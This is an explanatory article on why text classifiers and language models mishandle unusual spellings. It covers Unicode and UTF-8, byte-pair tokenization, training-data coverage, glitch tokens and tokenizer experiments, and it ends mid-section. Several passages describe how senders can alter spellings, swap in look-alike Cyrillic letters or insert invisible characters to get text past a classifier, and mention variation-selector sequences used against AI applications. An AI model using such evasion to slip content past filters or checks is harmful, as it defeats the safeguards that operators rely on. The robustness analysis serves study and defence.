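# Training-data coverage and the space of character strings: why text classifiers fail on unusual spellings

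## How written text becomes a classifier's input

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, or favourable or unfavourable for a review. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Developers train them on a corpus (a large body of text), part of which people have labelled. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output agrees with most of those labels. The finished classifier then receives text that its developers did not choose, some of which contains typing errors, letters from another alphabet, or invisible characters.

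*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), reports that people understand misspelt words without much effort, sometimes without noticing the misspelling, but that the same words lower the performance of software that classifies or translates text. A *readable variant* of a word is an altered spelling that a person still reads as that word.

*Coverage* is how much of a set of strings (sequences of characters) occurs in the training data. It can mean a share of the distinct strings or a share of the text people actually send, and the two figures can differ greatly. Low coverage of unusual spellings cannot fully explain why classifiers fail on them, because nearly every correct sentence more than a few words long is also missing from the training data, and classifiers get most of those right. A full explanation must also cover how a model relates a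 new string to strings in its training data, and why this fails for some strings that a person reads easily.

### From a shape on the screen to a label

When a film review contains the word *bad*, a reader sees three *glyphs*, the shapes a font gives to characters. The computer stores each character as a number, called its *code point*, from a list maintained by the Unicode Consortium, a standards body. The Consortium's *Introduction* to its standard explains that a code point identifies an abstract character with a name, such as "LATIN CAPITAL LETTER A", and that the standard leaves the drawing to fonts and software. A code point is written as U+ followed by a number in base sixteen, where the letters A to F stand for ten to fifteen. The word *bad* is U+0062, U+0061, U+0064.

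The Unicode Standard contains 172,808 characters, including 13,007 added in September 2026 (Unicode Consortium, 2026, *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0*). Unicode has 1,114,112 code points, so characters occupy a little under a sixth of them.

One of those characters is the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430), which Russian and many other languages use. In most fonts, it looks identical to the Latin a. If someone types *bаd* with the Cyrillic letter in the middle, readers can't tell the word from the original in those fonts, but the number for the middle letter changes from 97 to 1,072 in decimal.

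Files and networks carry text as bytes, groups of eight binary digits with 256 possible values. UTF-8 is the usual rule for turning code points into bytes. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) cites a count in which 98.3 per cent of websites used it in July 2024. Under the rules in *UTF-8* (Yergeau, 2003), a character takes one to four bytes, and if it takes only one, that byte holds the character's number. Latin a is therefore the single byte 61. Cyrillic а has a number too large for one byte, so it takes two. In binary, 0430 is 10000110000, which has eleven digits. UTF-8 puts the first five after the marker 110 and the last six after the marker 10. This gives 11010000 and 10110000, or D0 and B0 in base sixteen, neither of which matches the byte for Latin a. The Unicode Consortium also uses Cyrillic а as a worked example.

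A program called the *tokenizer* then cuts the string into *tokens*, which are units from a fixed list. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single byte. Many tokenizers use a list built by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a corpus, adds that pair to the list as a new unit, and repeats until the list reaches a size the developers chose in advance. In a toy corpus containing *bad* ten times, *sad* five times and *bag* four times, the pair a–d occurs fifteen times and b–a fourteen, so *ad* becomes a unit. The most common pair is then b–*ad*, with ten occurrences, so *bad* becomes the next unit. The procedure selects pairs only by frequency, regardless of what they mean or how the letters look.

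What happens to a character outside the list depends on the design. Older tokenizers replaced every such character with one shared placeholder for "unknown", which erased all differences among them. A tokenizer with *byte fallback* instead spells the character out in its UTF-8 bytes, each of which has a place on the list. No string is then impossible to enter, although the pieces may tell the model very little. With the toy list above and byte fallback, the two spellings of *bad* part ways like this:

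| Stage | *bad* with Latin a | *bаd* with Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| Glyphs | three, same appearance | three, same appearance |
| Code points | U+0062 U+0061 U+0064 | U+0062 U+0430 U+0064 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 62 61 64 | 62 D0 B0 64 |
| Tokens | one (the whole word) | four (b, D0, B0, d) |

A real tokenizer whose corpus includes Russian would very probably have a token for Cyrillic а, because the letter is so common, and would then split the altered word into three tokens rather than four. The model's training data would include many examples of that letter in Russian words but few of it between an English b and an English d, so a string can be unusual even when each of its parts is common.

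A *byte-level model* uses bytes as its units instead of a learned list of word pieces. A *pixel-based model* reads the text as an image, so it works from the glyphs. Other systems keep the ordinary tokenizer but first apply *normalisation*, which rewrites the text in a standard form.

The model stores an *embedding* for each token, a vector of perhaps several hundred learned numbers. The token's position on the list is used only to look up this vector, so tokens 500 and 501 have no more in common than tokens 500 and 40,000. The embeddings typically start out random. Training adjusts them without comparing the shapes of characters, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors. An *under-trained token*, which is on the list but rarely or never appeared in the training data, has had little of this adjustment.

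A model therefore doesn't connect the two letters just because they look identical, but it can learn to connect characters that have different numbers. Capital A is byte 41 and small a is byte 61, and *Bad* and *bad* may well be separate tokens, yet a model normally learns to treat the two words much alike because they appear in the same sorts of sentence in its training data. It could learn the same about *bаd* with a Cyrillic letter if the training data contained enough examples, but ordinary English text contains very few.

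The embeddings then pass through a stack of *layers*. In a transformer, the design most current language models use, each layer recomputes every token's vector from that vector and those of other tokens in the text. As a result, the vector for *bank* can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The surrounding words can also help a model interpret a damaged word, as they help a person. In "the acting was b?d and I left early", they suggest that the damaged word is "bad".

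After the last layer the classifier condenses the vectors into one score $z_k$ for each label $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores are 2 for "unfavourable" and 0 for "favourable", the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the program outputs "unfavourable". A chatbot asked for a label goes through the same stages, except that it assigns a probability to every token in its list and writes the label as text.

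### Four kinds of unusual input

An *out-of-distribution input* is one of a kind that is absent from the training data or very rare in it. Whether a string fits this description depends on the corpus. A page of Russian is ordinary input for a model trained on Russian, and a common English typing error may occur thousands of times in text from the web. The inputs that cause trouble fall roughly into four kinds, which differ in how well a reader can understand them.

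**Misspellings** visibly change a word's letters or their order. Swapping two neighbouring letters turns *nice* into *ncie*, and replacing one letter gives *nite*. A more drastic change keeps the first and last letters in place and shuffles the rest, as in *alusobte* for *absolute*. Sperduti and Moreo take these examples from a scheme with three categories and mention another with fourteen. The field has no agreed definition of a misspelling, and one would be hard to write because *nite* is also an informal spelling of *night*, so a reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell which word it is a variant of, and because some words have more than one correct spelling, such as *labor* and *labour*.

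**Homoglyphs and styled letters** change the code point while the letter stays recognisable. A *homoglyph* is a character that looks identical or nearly identical to another. Like the two letters a, the small o is a separate character in each script that uses it, here Latin, Cyrillic and Greek. The Unicode Consortium accepts the resulting confusion. Its *General Structure* chapter sets out a policy of giving letters of different scripts different characters even where they agree in sound, meaning or appearance.

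Unicode encodes the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic alphabets separately for practical reasons. Many older encodings already did so, and text has to survive conversion to Unicode and back. The Unicode Consortium cites library catalogue formats and a Japanese standard that lists Greek and Cyrillic separately from Latin, and adds that the few encodings that merged the alphabets were special-purpose ones that exchange text poorly with the rest. Merging would also make capital letters ambiguous. For example, three different characters look like a capital D with a bar through it, but each has its own lowercase form, so software could not determine which lowercase letter to produce from a single merged character.

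Styled letters such as the double-struck 𝔸 come from mathematics, where they have their own meanings. 𝔸 therefore has its own code point, U+1D538, and takes four bytes (F0 9D 94 B8), while plain A takes one. People also use such letters to decorate user names. Some spellings, such as *cl0sed* with a zero for the o, could count as either styling or misspelling.

**Invisible characters** add code points that have no glyph of their own. Most have a legitimate use. For example, the emoji of a woman juggling, with a medium skin tone, consists of five code points: a juggler, a skin tone, an invisible joiner (U+200D), a female sign, and an invisible *variation selector* that selects the colourful form of the sign before it. Di Cristofaro shows that such sequences can disrupt even simple counting. He added emojis and look-alike letters to the sentence "No matter what, love is love!", so that a person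 would count eight units. Of three programs that linguists use to count words, one counted nine and the other two counted thirteen. (His "tokens" are running words rather than a language model's tokens, but software splits the text in both cases.) Invisible characters can also cause harm where they have no function. In version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium added recommendations for making improper variation selectors visible, because researchers had shown that sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications.

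**Rare but legitimate characters** appear in text that nobody is trying to disguise. The sign for the dirham, the currency of the United Arab Emirates, received its code point, U+20C3, only in Unicode 18.0. The country's monetary authority had authorised the symbol more than a year earlier, but there was no standard way to type it. A price with this sign is correct text, but training data from before September 2026 are very unlikely to contain the code point in its new role. Most of the other characters added in that version will appear far less often in messages, since 11,328 of the 13,007 additions belong to China's historical Seal script.

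Unlike the other examples, the dirham sign is not a variant of something familiar. A reader can still recover the ordinary word from a misspelling, a Cyrillic а or a stray joiner, so the model could in principle relate the new string to a known one. A new symbol has no known counterpart, so both the model and a reader who has never seen it must guess its meaning from context.

### Accidents, intentions and two ways to count errors

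A typing slip and a deliberate alteration can produce the same string. Deliberate alterations are not always hostile. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of *wow* with a long row of extra o's for emphasis, and they note that people also respell words to mark a dialect, show that they belong to a group or avoid censorship. Others do it to get spam or abuse past a filter. How the sender arrives at the string matters for a classifier, because an accidental misspelling is made without regard to the classifier's output, while a sender who wants a particular wrong label can try one spelling after another until one works.

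Each case calls for its own measure. For accidents, the natural one is the average error: the share of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly when alterations turn up as often as they do in real use. Against a sender who searches, what counts is the worst case. *Robust accuracy* is the share of examples that a model labels correctly under every allowed alteration. If $f$ is the classifier, $y_i$ the correct label of example $x_i$, and $A(x_i)$ the set containing that example and all its allowed alterations, then over $n$ examples

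$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single failure anywhere in the set makes the whole example count as a failure.

A classifier can have a low average error and still have a robust accuracy of zero. Suppose each of a thousand messages has a hundred equally likely spellings, and the classifier errs on exactly one spelling of each. Its average error is 1 per cent, which many operators would accept. Its robust accuracy is zero, because a sender who tries enough spellings can get every message mislabelled. Robust accuracy also depends heavily on which alterations the set $A$ allows. The set stays small if it allows only one swapped pair of letters per message, but becomes far too large to test exhaustively if it allows any number of homoglyphs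 and invisible characters. A figure for robust accuracy therefore means little without a description of the alterations allowed.

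## How much of the space of strings a training corpus covers

No corpus can list every spelling that a classifier might receive, and a short calculation gives the scale of the shortfall. Take a word of $n$ letters in a 26-letter alphabet and allow one edit. A typist can delete any of the $n$ letters, swap any of the $n-1$ neighbouring pairs, replace any letter with one of 25 others, or insert one of 26 letters at any of $n+1$ places. The number of possible edits is

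$$n + (n-1) + 25n + 26(n+1) = 53n + 25$$

The number of different strings is slightly smaller, because some edits have the same result. Inserting an o before or after the o in *cost* gives *coost* either way. Peter Norvig's tutorial *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* contains a short program that builds the whole set, and for the eight-letter string *somthing* it returns 442 strings. One of these is *somthing* itself, because the program also replaces letters with themselves. That leaves 441 altered strings, compared with the formula's 449.

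A five-letter word has at most 290 one-edit variants, or 291 possible spellings counting the original. A sentence of ten such words can take up to $291^{10}$ forms, or about $4 \times 10^{24}$. Homoglyphs multiply the count in the same way. If every letter of an eight-letter word has three look-alikes, each position offers four choices and the word has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ spellings, which look nearly identical on the screen. Ten such words have about $10^{48}$ spellings. Invisible characters raise the count further, since a sender can insert as many as the program accepts.

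Training corpora are tiny by comparison. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, count 334 billion tokens in the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and emails. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, count about 171 billion in C4-en, a cleaned collection of English web pages. A corpus of $N$ tokens contains at most $N$ different ten-token sequences, because each sequence starts at one of the tokens. Even if every such sequence in the Pile were a variant of the same ten-word sentence, the Pile would hold fewer than one in ten trillion of that sentence's spellings, and a corpus a thousand times larger would hold fewer than one in ten billion.

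A dictionary of 50,000 eight-letter words would have about 3.3 billion homoglyph spellings, roughly a hundredth of the Pile's token count, and a program could list them all. The number becomes too large to list only when altered words are combined into sentences.

### Distinct strings and the text people send

The fractions above count every string once, however unlikely it is. Of the $4 \times 10^{24}$ forms of the ten-word sentence, about 97 per cent have an error in all ten words, and hardly anyone types like that. Only 2,901 forms have errors in at most one word.

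The textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives error rates from 1–2 per cent for people carefully retyping printed text to 10–15 per cent for web searches. If a typist misspells 2 per cent of words, always by one edit and independently of the other words, the 2,901 forms account for 98 per cent of the sentences this person produces. At an error rate of 15 per cent, they still account for 54 per cent. Allowing a second altered word increases the number of forms to 3.8 million and their share to 82 per cent. A corpus could therefore cover most of the text that people send while containing a negligible share of the distinct strings.

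Real errors are more concentrated still, because some slips are much more common than others. Jurafsky and Martin work through the misspelling *acress* with error counts from 1990. Typists who meant *ct* left out the t about 117 times in a million, but they typed r for c only about 0.2 times in a million. The frequency of the intended word matters too. In the chapter's corpus of 404 million words, *across* occurs 120,844 times and *cress* only 220 times. Multiplying the error rates by the word frequencies and adding up the possible sources gives about 7.5 occurrences of *acress* per billion words. If people typed 300 billion words with the same error rates, they would type *acress* more than 2,000 times. Edited text would contain it less often, but a string that appears in no dictionary can still appear many times in a model's training data.

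Word frequencies in general follow a steep curve. Under Zipf's law, an approximate regularity of natural text, the $r$-th most common word occurs about $1/r$ times as often as the most common one. If a text had a million distinct word forms and obeyed this exactly, the thousand most common would be 0.1 per cent of the forms and about 52 per cent of the running text. Heaps' law describes how the number of distinct forms $V$ grows with the length $N$ of the text:

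$$V \approx K N^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a corpus a hundred times larger contains only ten times as many distinct forms. New forms keep appearing as the corpus grows, but they make up a shrinking share of the added text. Misspellings probably behave similarly, since the frequency of a misspelling depends on how often people use the intended word.

Sperduti and Moreo distinguish natural misspellings, which occur in real text, from synthetic ones, which a program makes by rule. A program that picks edits uniformly at random produces mostly strings that people seldom type, so a classifier's test results on them may not be a good measure of how it handles everyday errors. Those results can be more relevant when a sender is searching for a spelling that evades a filter.

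Much of the raw count also consists of random letter sequences that nobody can read. These have no correct label, so a classifier can't meaningfully fail on them. Other edits produce a different word, as when *bad* becomes *sad*, *bag* or *band*. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies in which 25 to 40 per cent of spelling errors were valid English words, such as *minuets* in "about fifteen minuets". The corpus covers these strings, but the writer meant a different word.

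### Correct sentences are new as well

Merrill and colleagues measured how much ordinary writing is absent from the Pile, a training corpus. They built an index that can find a sequence of any length in the Pile, then looked up sequences from the first 1,000 tokens of 500 documents from Reddit and scientific papers, all dated after the Pile was collected. The Pile lacked 5 per cent of the two-token sequences, 98 per cent of the ten-token sequences and 100 per cent of the hundred-token sequences.

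The dates matter because of duplicates. Merrill and colleagues also tried the Pile's validation set, the part held back for testing, and found that 2.4 per cent of its documents appeared word for word in the training set. These duplicates would have made ordinary writing look less new than it is.

Earlier work with a much smaller corpus also found that longer sequences are more often missing from the training text. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), 6 per cent of word pairs and 31 per cent of word triples in the test text were absent from the training text. Text written by language models shows a similar pattern. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) compares only sequences of four to six tokens, because almost all shorter ones occur in the training data and almost all longer ones don't.

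Classifiers handle most of this new text because its parts are familiar. For each position in the later documents, Merrill and colleagues also measured the longest sequence ending there that occurred in the Pile, and the average length was 4.74 tokens. A new sentence is thus a chain of overlapping short sequences that appeared in the training data, and training has adjusted the model to combine them.

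An altered word can break this chain at a much shorter length. When *bаd* is spelled with a Cyrillic а, its first two letters are already a rare pair. Merrill and colleagues found that models predict the end of a sequence better the more often that sequence occurred in training, so the degree of rarity also matters.

A gap in coverage causes failure when little of what the model has learned from other strings applies to the new one. Models can overcome some gaps that seem large. Sperduti and Moreo note that some language models, especially commercial ones, are already highly robust to misspellings, but they also cite evidence that misspellings still reduce the performance of the latest models.

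### Characters, tokens and combinations

A new string can be unfamiliar because of a character, a token or a combination of tokens. The remedy depends on which it is.

Entirely new characters are the rarest case, and byte fallback turns most of them into new sequences of bytes that already appear in the training data. The new dirham sign has the UTF-8 bytes E2 83 83. The older euro sign (E2 82 AC) also starts with E2, and other existing characters use the byte 83. A tokenizer with byte fallback can therefore encode the dirham sign as three tokens whose embeddings have all had some training, even though the model was never trained on them in this order.

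The byte fallback is sometimes incomplete. Land and Bartolo (2024) report in *Fishing for Magikarp* that StarCoder2, a family of models for computer code, has no token for the byte F1. No character defined at the time used that byte, but software can still insert code points that do. The tokenizer then substitutes a marker that normally signals the end of a document, so the model receives a false boundary in the middle of the text.

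Unfamiliar, or under-trained, tokens exist partly because developers often build the tokenizer's vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another. A single document can also put a token in the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several of StarCoder2's odd tokens to one file that demonstrated long Java variable names by repeating dummy Latin, and others to a file of solutions to a word game.

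Most new text, whether or not it is spelled correctly, consists of well-trained tokens in a new combination. "The acting was dreadful but the costumes were superb" may be absent from a corpus that contains each of its words thousands of times. A misspelling can also consist entirely of common tokens, but the model may never have learned to combine them into the intended word. An unfamiliar token is a more basic obstacle than an unfamiliar combination because of how training changes embeddings.

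### What training does to a token that never appears

A model learns in small steps. At each step, it processes a group of training texts called a *batch* and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. It then adjusts each of its learned numbers using the *gradient*, which gives how quickly and in which direction the loss would change as that number increases.

Let $E_i$ be the input embedding of token $i$, let $i_t$ be the token at position $t$ of the batch, and let $x_t$ be the vector that enters the first layer there. The loss $L$ depends on $E_i$ only through the positions where token $i$ occurs, so

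$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_i} = \sum_{t:\, i_t = i} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}$$

If the token is absent from the batch, the sum has no terms, so the gradient is zero. Training on that batch changes the rest of the model without adjusting this vector to match.

Many developers also use *weight decay*, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. In its simplest form, with step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the update is

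$$E_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,E_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_i}$$

If a token never appears in the training data, only weight decay changes its vector. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.0003$ and a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.1$, a hundred thousand steps shrink the vector to about 5 per cent of its original length. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its random starting value. In either case, the vector holds no information about what the token means.

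Land and Bartolo found that the embeddings of unused tokens did not shrink to zero in version 1 of OLMo, an open language model with public training data, because it applied no decay to its embeddings. Version 1.7 applied decay, and its unused embeddings are close to zero. In the GPT-NeoX and Pythia models, decay affected only the embedding values in use at each step, so the embeddings of absent tokens did not shrink to zero.

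The argument changes if a model has *tied embeddings*, which means that it uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. To predict the next token, a language model compares its final vector $h$ with an output vector $u_i$ for every token on the list. The score is $u_i \cdot h$, and the softmax formula from the previous section turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient for one prediction is

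$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \left(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]\right) h$$

A token that is never correct still has a gradient of $p_i h$, and each update moves its vector a little further away from $h$. The same predictions push all unused tokens, so their vectors come to point in similar directions. With tied embeddings, training therefore changes the vectors that the model reads for these tokens, but the change reflects only that the model should never predict them and does not help distinguish one unused token from another.

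Developers often make a classifier by training a language model further on labelled examples. A token missing from those examples gets no gradient on the input side, so it keeps roughly the embedding it had from the earlier training. This does little harm for a common word, because its embedding is already informative and resembles those of related words in the labelled text. A token that was also missing from the earlier training has an embedding with no learned meaning.

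### Finding under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens became well known through the string *SolidGoldMagikarp*, which has its own token in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), Rumbelow and Watkins gave the first systematic account in 2023, identifying a set of tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly. People call them *glitch tokens* because they cause strange output.

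Land and Bartolo developed a way to find them automatically from the embeddings. For models with separate input and output vectors, they use the length of the input embedding, since weight decay makes unused vectors short. For tied embeddings they need known examples of unused tokens, such as placeholders that the developers reserved for later. They average the output vectors of these examples to get a reference vector $u_{\text{ref}}$ and compute the cosine distance of every token from it:

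$$C_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

A small distance means the token points in the same direction as the unused ones. *MUTANT* (2025), on the design of multilingual tokenizers, applies the same idea using dummy tokens added as references, which ensures that they never occurred in training.

A suspicious embedding doesn't prove that a model will misbehave, so Land and Bartolo test the 2 per cent of tokens that rank as most suspicious. They use three prompts that make a normal token very easy to predict, for instance by repeating it many times. If the token's probability stays below 1 per cent on all three, they count it as confirmed.

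Because OLMo 1.7's training data are open, the researchers could check their method against actual token counts. The indicators correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in training, across ten orders of magnitude. The researchers also ran the repetition test on 49,575 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary, and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens had already found 175 of them. The embeddings are therefore a good indicator of how often a token appeared in training, at least in OLMo 1.7.

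Across the models they studied, the confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. Apart from a large vocabulary, the factor that stood out most was a mismatch between the text behind the tokenizer and the text behind the model. Groups of models that share a tokenizer illustrate this:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 | 999 |
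| Phi-2 | reused from GPT-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-J | reused from GPT-2 | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | built from the Pile, the model's own training data | 10 | 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | same kind of match as GPT-NeoX | 14 | 993 |
| OLMo 1.7 | reused from GPT-NeoX | 175 | 993 |

*SolidGoldMagikarp* is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The comparison within the GPT-2 group is imperfect because GPT-2 has tied embeddings and the other two models don't, so Land and Bartolo had to select candidates differently. The three models in the other group all have separate embeddings, and the contrast among them is larger.

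Many under-trained tokens are strings that nobody would type by accident, such as user names and fragments of code, but others are more ordinary. In GPT-2, the tab and the carriage return (a character that ends lines in some text files) appear untrained, which suggests that the developers cleaned the training text in a way that users' text may not be cleaned. The language of the input also matters. *From Where Words Come* (2026) applies Land and Bartolo's software to three code models. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most of the under-trained tokens are words or characters from non-Latin scripts, while in StarCoder2 44 per cent are variable names or parts of them.

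The figure of 0.1 to 1 per cent probably understates the problem for unusual characters. Land and Bartolo leave out tokens that hold only part of a character's bytes, because they can't easily put these into a prompt, but tokenizers split rare characters into these tokens. They also test whether a model can produce a token, whereas a classifier only has to read it. They acknowledge that some tokens pass the test and still cause errors.

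### Fragments that misspellings bring to the surface

A misspelling of an everyday word can produce tokens left over from building the tokenizer's list, though not *SolidGoldMagikarp*. In the toy corpus of the previous section, byte-pair encoding first created *ad* and then *bad*. The most common remaining pair is s–*ad*, so *sad* comes next. Every *ad* in the corpus now belongs to a longer token, so *ad* stays on the list but would never appear as a token when a model is trained on this corpus. If someone types *baad*, the tokenizer can't form *bad* and returns b, a and *ad*, and the embedding for *ad* is untrained.

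Sun and colleagues looked for such leftovers in six real tokenizers. For each token they counted how often it stands alone in the tokenized text ($F_1$) and how often the longer tokens built from it occur ($F_2$), and then computed

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}$$

A low $R$ means the token served mainly as a step towards longer ones. Some useful pieces, such as the prefix *re*, also have a low $R$, so Sun and colleagues kept tokens that occur next to many different neighbours. A leftover such as *includ* has few neighbours, because almost nothing follows it except *e*, *ed*, *es* or *ing*. By this definition, leftovers make up between 4 per cent (BLOOM) and 10 per cent (Gemma 3) of the English part of the vocabulary. These percentages depend on the cut-offs and measure rarity in C4-en rather than in the models' own training data. They can't be compared directly with Land and Bartolo's figures.

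The main example from Sun and colleagues is *asssembly*, with an extra s. The correct word is one token, but the misspelling splits into *ass* and the leftover fragment *sembly*. To measure the effect, they altered 10,000 questions from a question-answering test so that each contained such a fragment. The score of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion learned numbers, fell by 1.78 points from just over 81 out of 100, and the larger Qwen3-32B lost 0.98 points. These losses are modest for text designed to exploit a weakness, presumably because the rest of the question helped the models recover the word.

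Sun and colleagues then removed the leftovers from the tokenizer without retraining the models, so that the same misspellings were split into more common pieces. The losses shrank to 0.82 and 0.29 points. However, their figures imply that scores on the original questions dropped by about half a point. Scores on the misspelt questions rose by 0.50 points for the smaller model and 0.18 for the larger. In this experiment, rare fragments therefore seem to cause only a little of the loss from misspellings, which was already small.

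*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a broader audit of current models, reports much higher failure rates. It tested every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, by having each model repeat the token's text, spell it out and count its characters. Between 11.9 and 19.5 per cent of the tokens failed at least one task, and the paper's counts imply that 6.8 to 9.6 per cent failed plain repetition. The rates are higher partly because *GlitchPatch* counts any inexact copy as a failure, whereas Land and Bartolo count a token only if the model gives it almost no probability even after many examples.

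Lack of exposure can't explain all of these failures. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 share the same 128,256 tokens, but the smaller model failed on 22,026 of them and the larger on 15,878. Size evidently helps a model make use of its training data.

Tang and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and replacing a faulty token with a sequence of other tokens that spells exactly the same bytes. On average, 85 per cent of the faulty tokens then passed all three tasks. In one example, a model asked about *fortawesome*, the name behind a library of icons, described a game about building forts until the replacement restored the right answer. The text was the same both times, so the string's absence from the corpus could not have caused the wrong answer. The model had relevant knowledge that it did not use when given the original token.

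Well-trained pieces were not enough by themselves. Tang and colleagues found each replacement by trying several candidates and keeping the one that worked best. When they instead undid only the last merge that created the faulty token, the success rate fell to between 38 and 44 per cent in the three models they compared.

Removing those merges from the tokenizer altogether made the models fail on some words they had handled well before. One of the faulty tokens in Qwen3.8 was *rastructure*, an intermediate token in building *Infrastructure*. Without it, the tokenizer split *Infrastructure* into three tokens, and the model began to fail the tests on a common, correctly spelt word. Across the vocabulary, Qwen3.8 now failed at least one task on 6.5 per cent of the tokens it had previously handled well, and the smaller Llama model did so on 9.7 per cent.

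## How a small change of spelling becomes a large change of input

A byte-pair encoding tokenizer encodes a word by splitting it into bytes and applying its merges in the order it learned them, so changing a letter can block every merge that needed the original. For example, suppose a tokenizer has learned six merges, in this order: o + r, d + o, c + t, r + o, *do* + *ct*, and *doct* + *or*. The table shows the results for *doctor*, for *doctro*, with the last two letters swapped, and for *dоctor*, where the first o is the Cyrillic о (U+043E, or D0 BE in UTF-8).

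| Merge | *doctor* | *doctro* | *dоctor* with Cyrillic о |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | d o c t o r | d o c t r o | d D0 BE c t o r |
| 1. o + r | d o c t or | no change | d D0 BE c t or |
| 2. d + o | do c t or | do c t r o | no change |
| 3. c + t | do ct or | do ct r o | d D0 BE ct or |
| 4. r + o | no change | do ct ro | no change |
| 5. do + ct | doct or | doct ro | no change |
| 6. doct + or | doctor | no change | no change |

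The correct spelling, *doctor*, becomes one token. In *doctro*, r comes before o, so the tokenizer never forms the *or* that the last merge needs. Replacing the first o with a Cyrillic one blocks more merges, because *do* needs a Latin o, *doct* needs *do*, and *doctor* needs *doct*. The word then becomes five tokens, or four if the list also has a merge for the bytes D0 and BE. If the Cyrillic letter replaced the second o instead, the tokenizer would still build *doct*.

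Real tokenizers treat the typing error in much the same way. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tokenizers of GPT-2 and GPT-4o keep *doctor* whole and split *doctro* into *doct* and *ro*, as the six merges do. Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the misspelling into *do*, *ct* and *ro*, and that of mBERT, an older multilingual model, splits it into *doc* and *tro*. The misspelling shares no token with the correct word in any of these tokenizers.

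### Distance in characters and distance in tokens

Edit distance expresses the difference in numbers. It is the smallest number of units that one must insert, delete, replace or swap with a neighbour to turn one sequence into another. The units can be characters, bytes or tokens. With the same six merges, the distances from *doctor* are:

| Spelling | Character edits | Byte edits | Tokens | Token edits |
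|---|---|---|---|---|
| *doctors* | 1 | 1 | doctor, s | 1 |
| *doctro* | 1 | 1 | doct, ro | 2 |
| *doktor* | 1 | 1 | do, k, t, or | 4 |
| *dоctor* (Cyrillic о) | 1 | 2 | d, D0, BE, ct, or | 5 |
| *𝕕𝕠𝕔𝕥𝕠𝕣* | 6 | 24 | 24 single bytes | 24 |

The first four spellings are each one character away from *doctor*, but they range from one to five tokens away. The plural keeps the original token and adds another. The other three lose that token and its vector, where training had stored most of the model's information about the word.

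A misspelling that greatly changes a word's tokens sometimes produces a better set of tokens than the correct spelling. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish word *saatteki*, formed from *saat* (hour), and its misspelling *saatdeki*. The tokenizers of BLOOM and Gemma 2 split the correct form into *sa*, *atte* and *ki*, but they split the misspelling into *saat*, *de* and *ki*, which keeps the word for hour whole. The mBERT tokenizer replaces *ineğin*, the correct Turkish word for "cow's", with its placeholder for unknown text, but splits the misspelling *inekin* into two ordinary tokens.

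Two spellings with different tokens can still be close together inside the model. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) examined the input embeddings of six language models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The nearest neighbours of *run* were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark. Training had evidently brought these separate tokens together, as it does with *Bad* and *bad*. Training can also move a common misspelling such as *teh* close to *the* if the misspelling has its own token. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web text is more likely to have a single token for *teh* than one built from edited text.

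### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

It is hard to measure how much the tokenizer matters by comparing released models, because they also differ in size, design and training data. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters with the same design, training procedure and mixture of texts, but each with a different existing tokenizer. They also gave the models the same starting values, including the same embedding for any token that two tokenizers shared. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and 15 billion each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

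The test has 4,941 items. At its core are 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France or the number of days in a week, which native speakers translated into the other four languages and then altered by hand. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. Altıntaş and colleagues measured the share of a model's original accuracy that an alteration removes:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{A_{\text{plain}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{plain}}}$$

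The fourteen models answered 95 per cent of the plain English questions correctly on average. A relative drop of 0.15 lowers that to about 81 per cent. Random guessing among the four possible answers would give 25 per cent, a relative drop of about 0.74.

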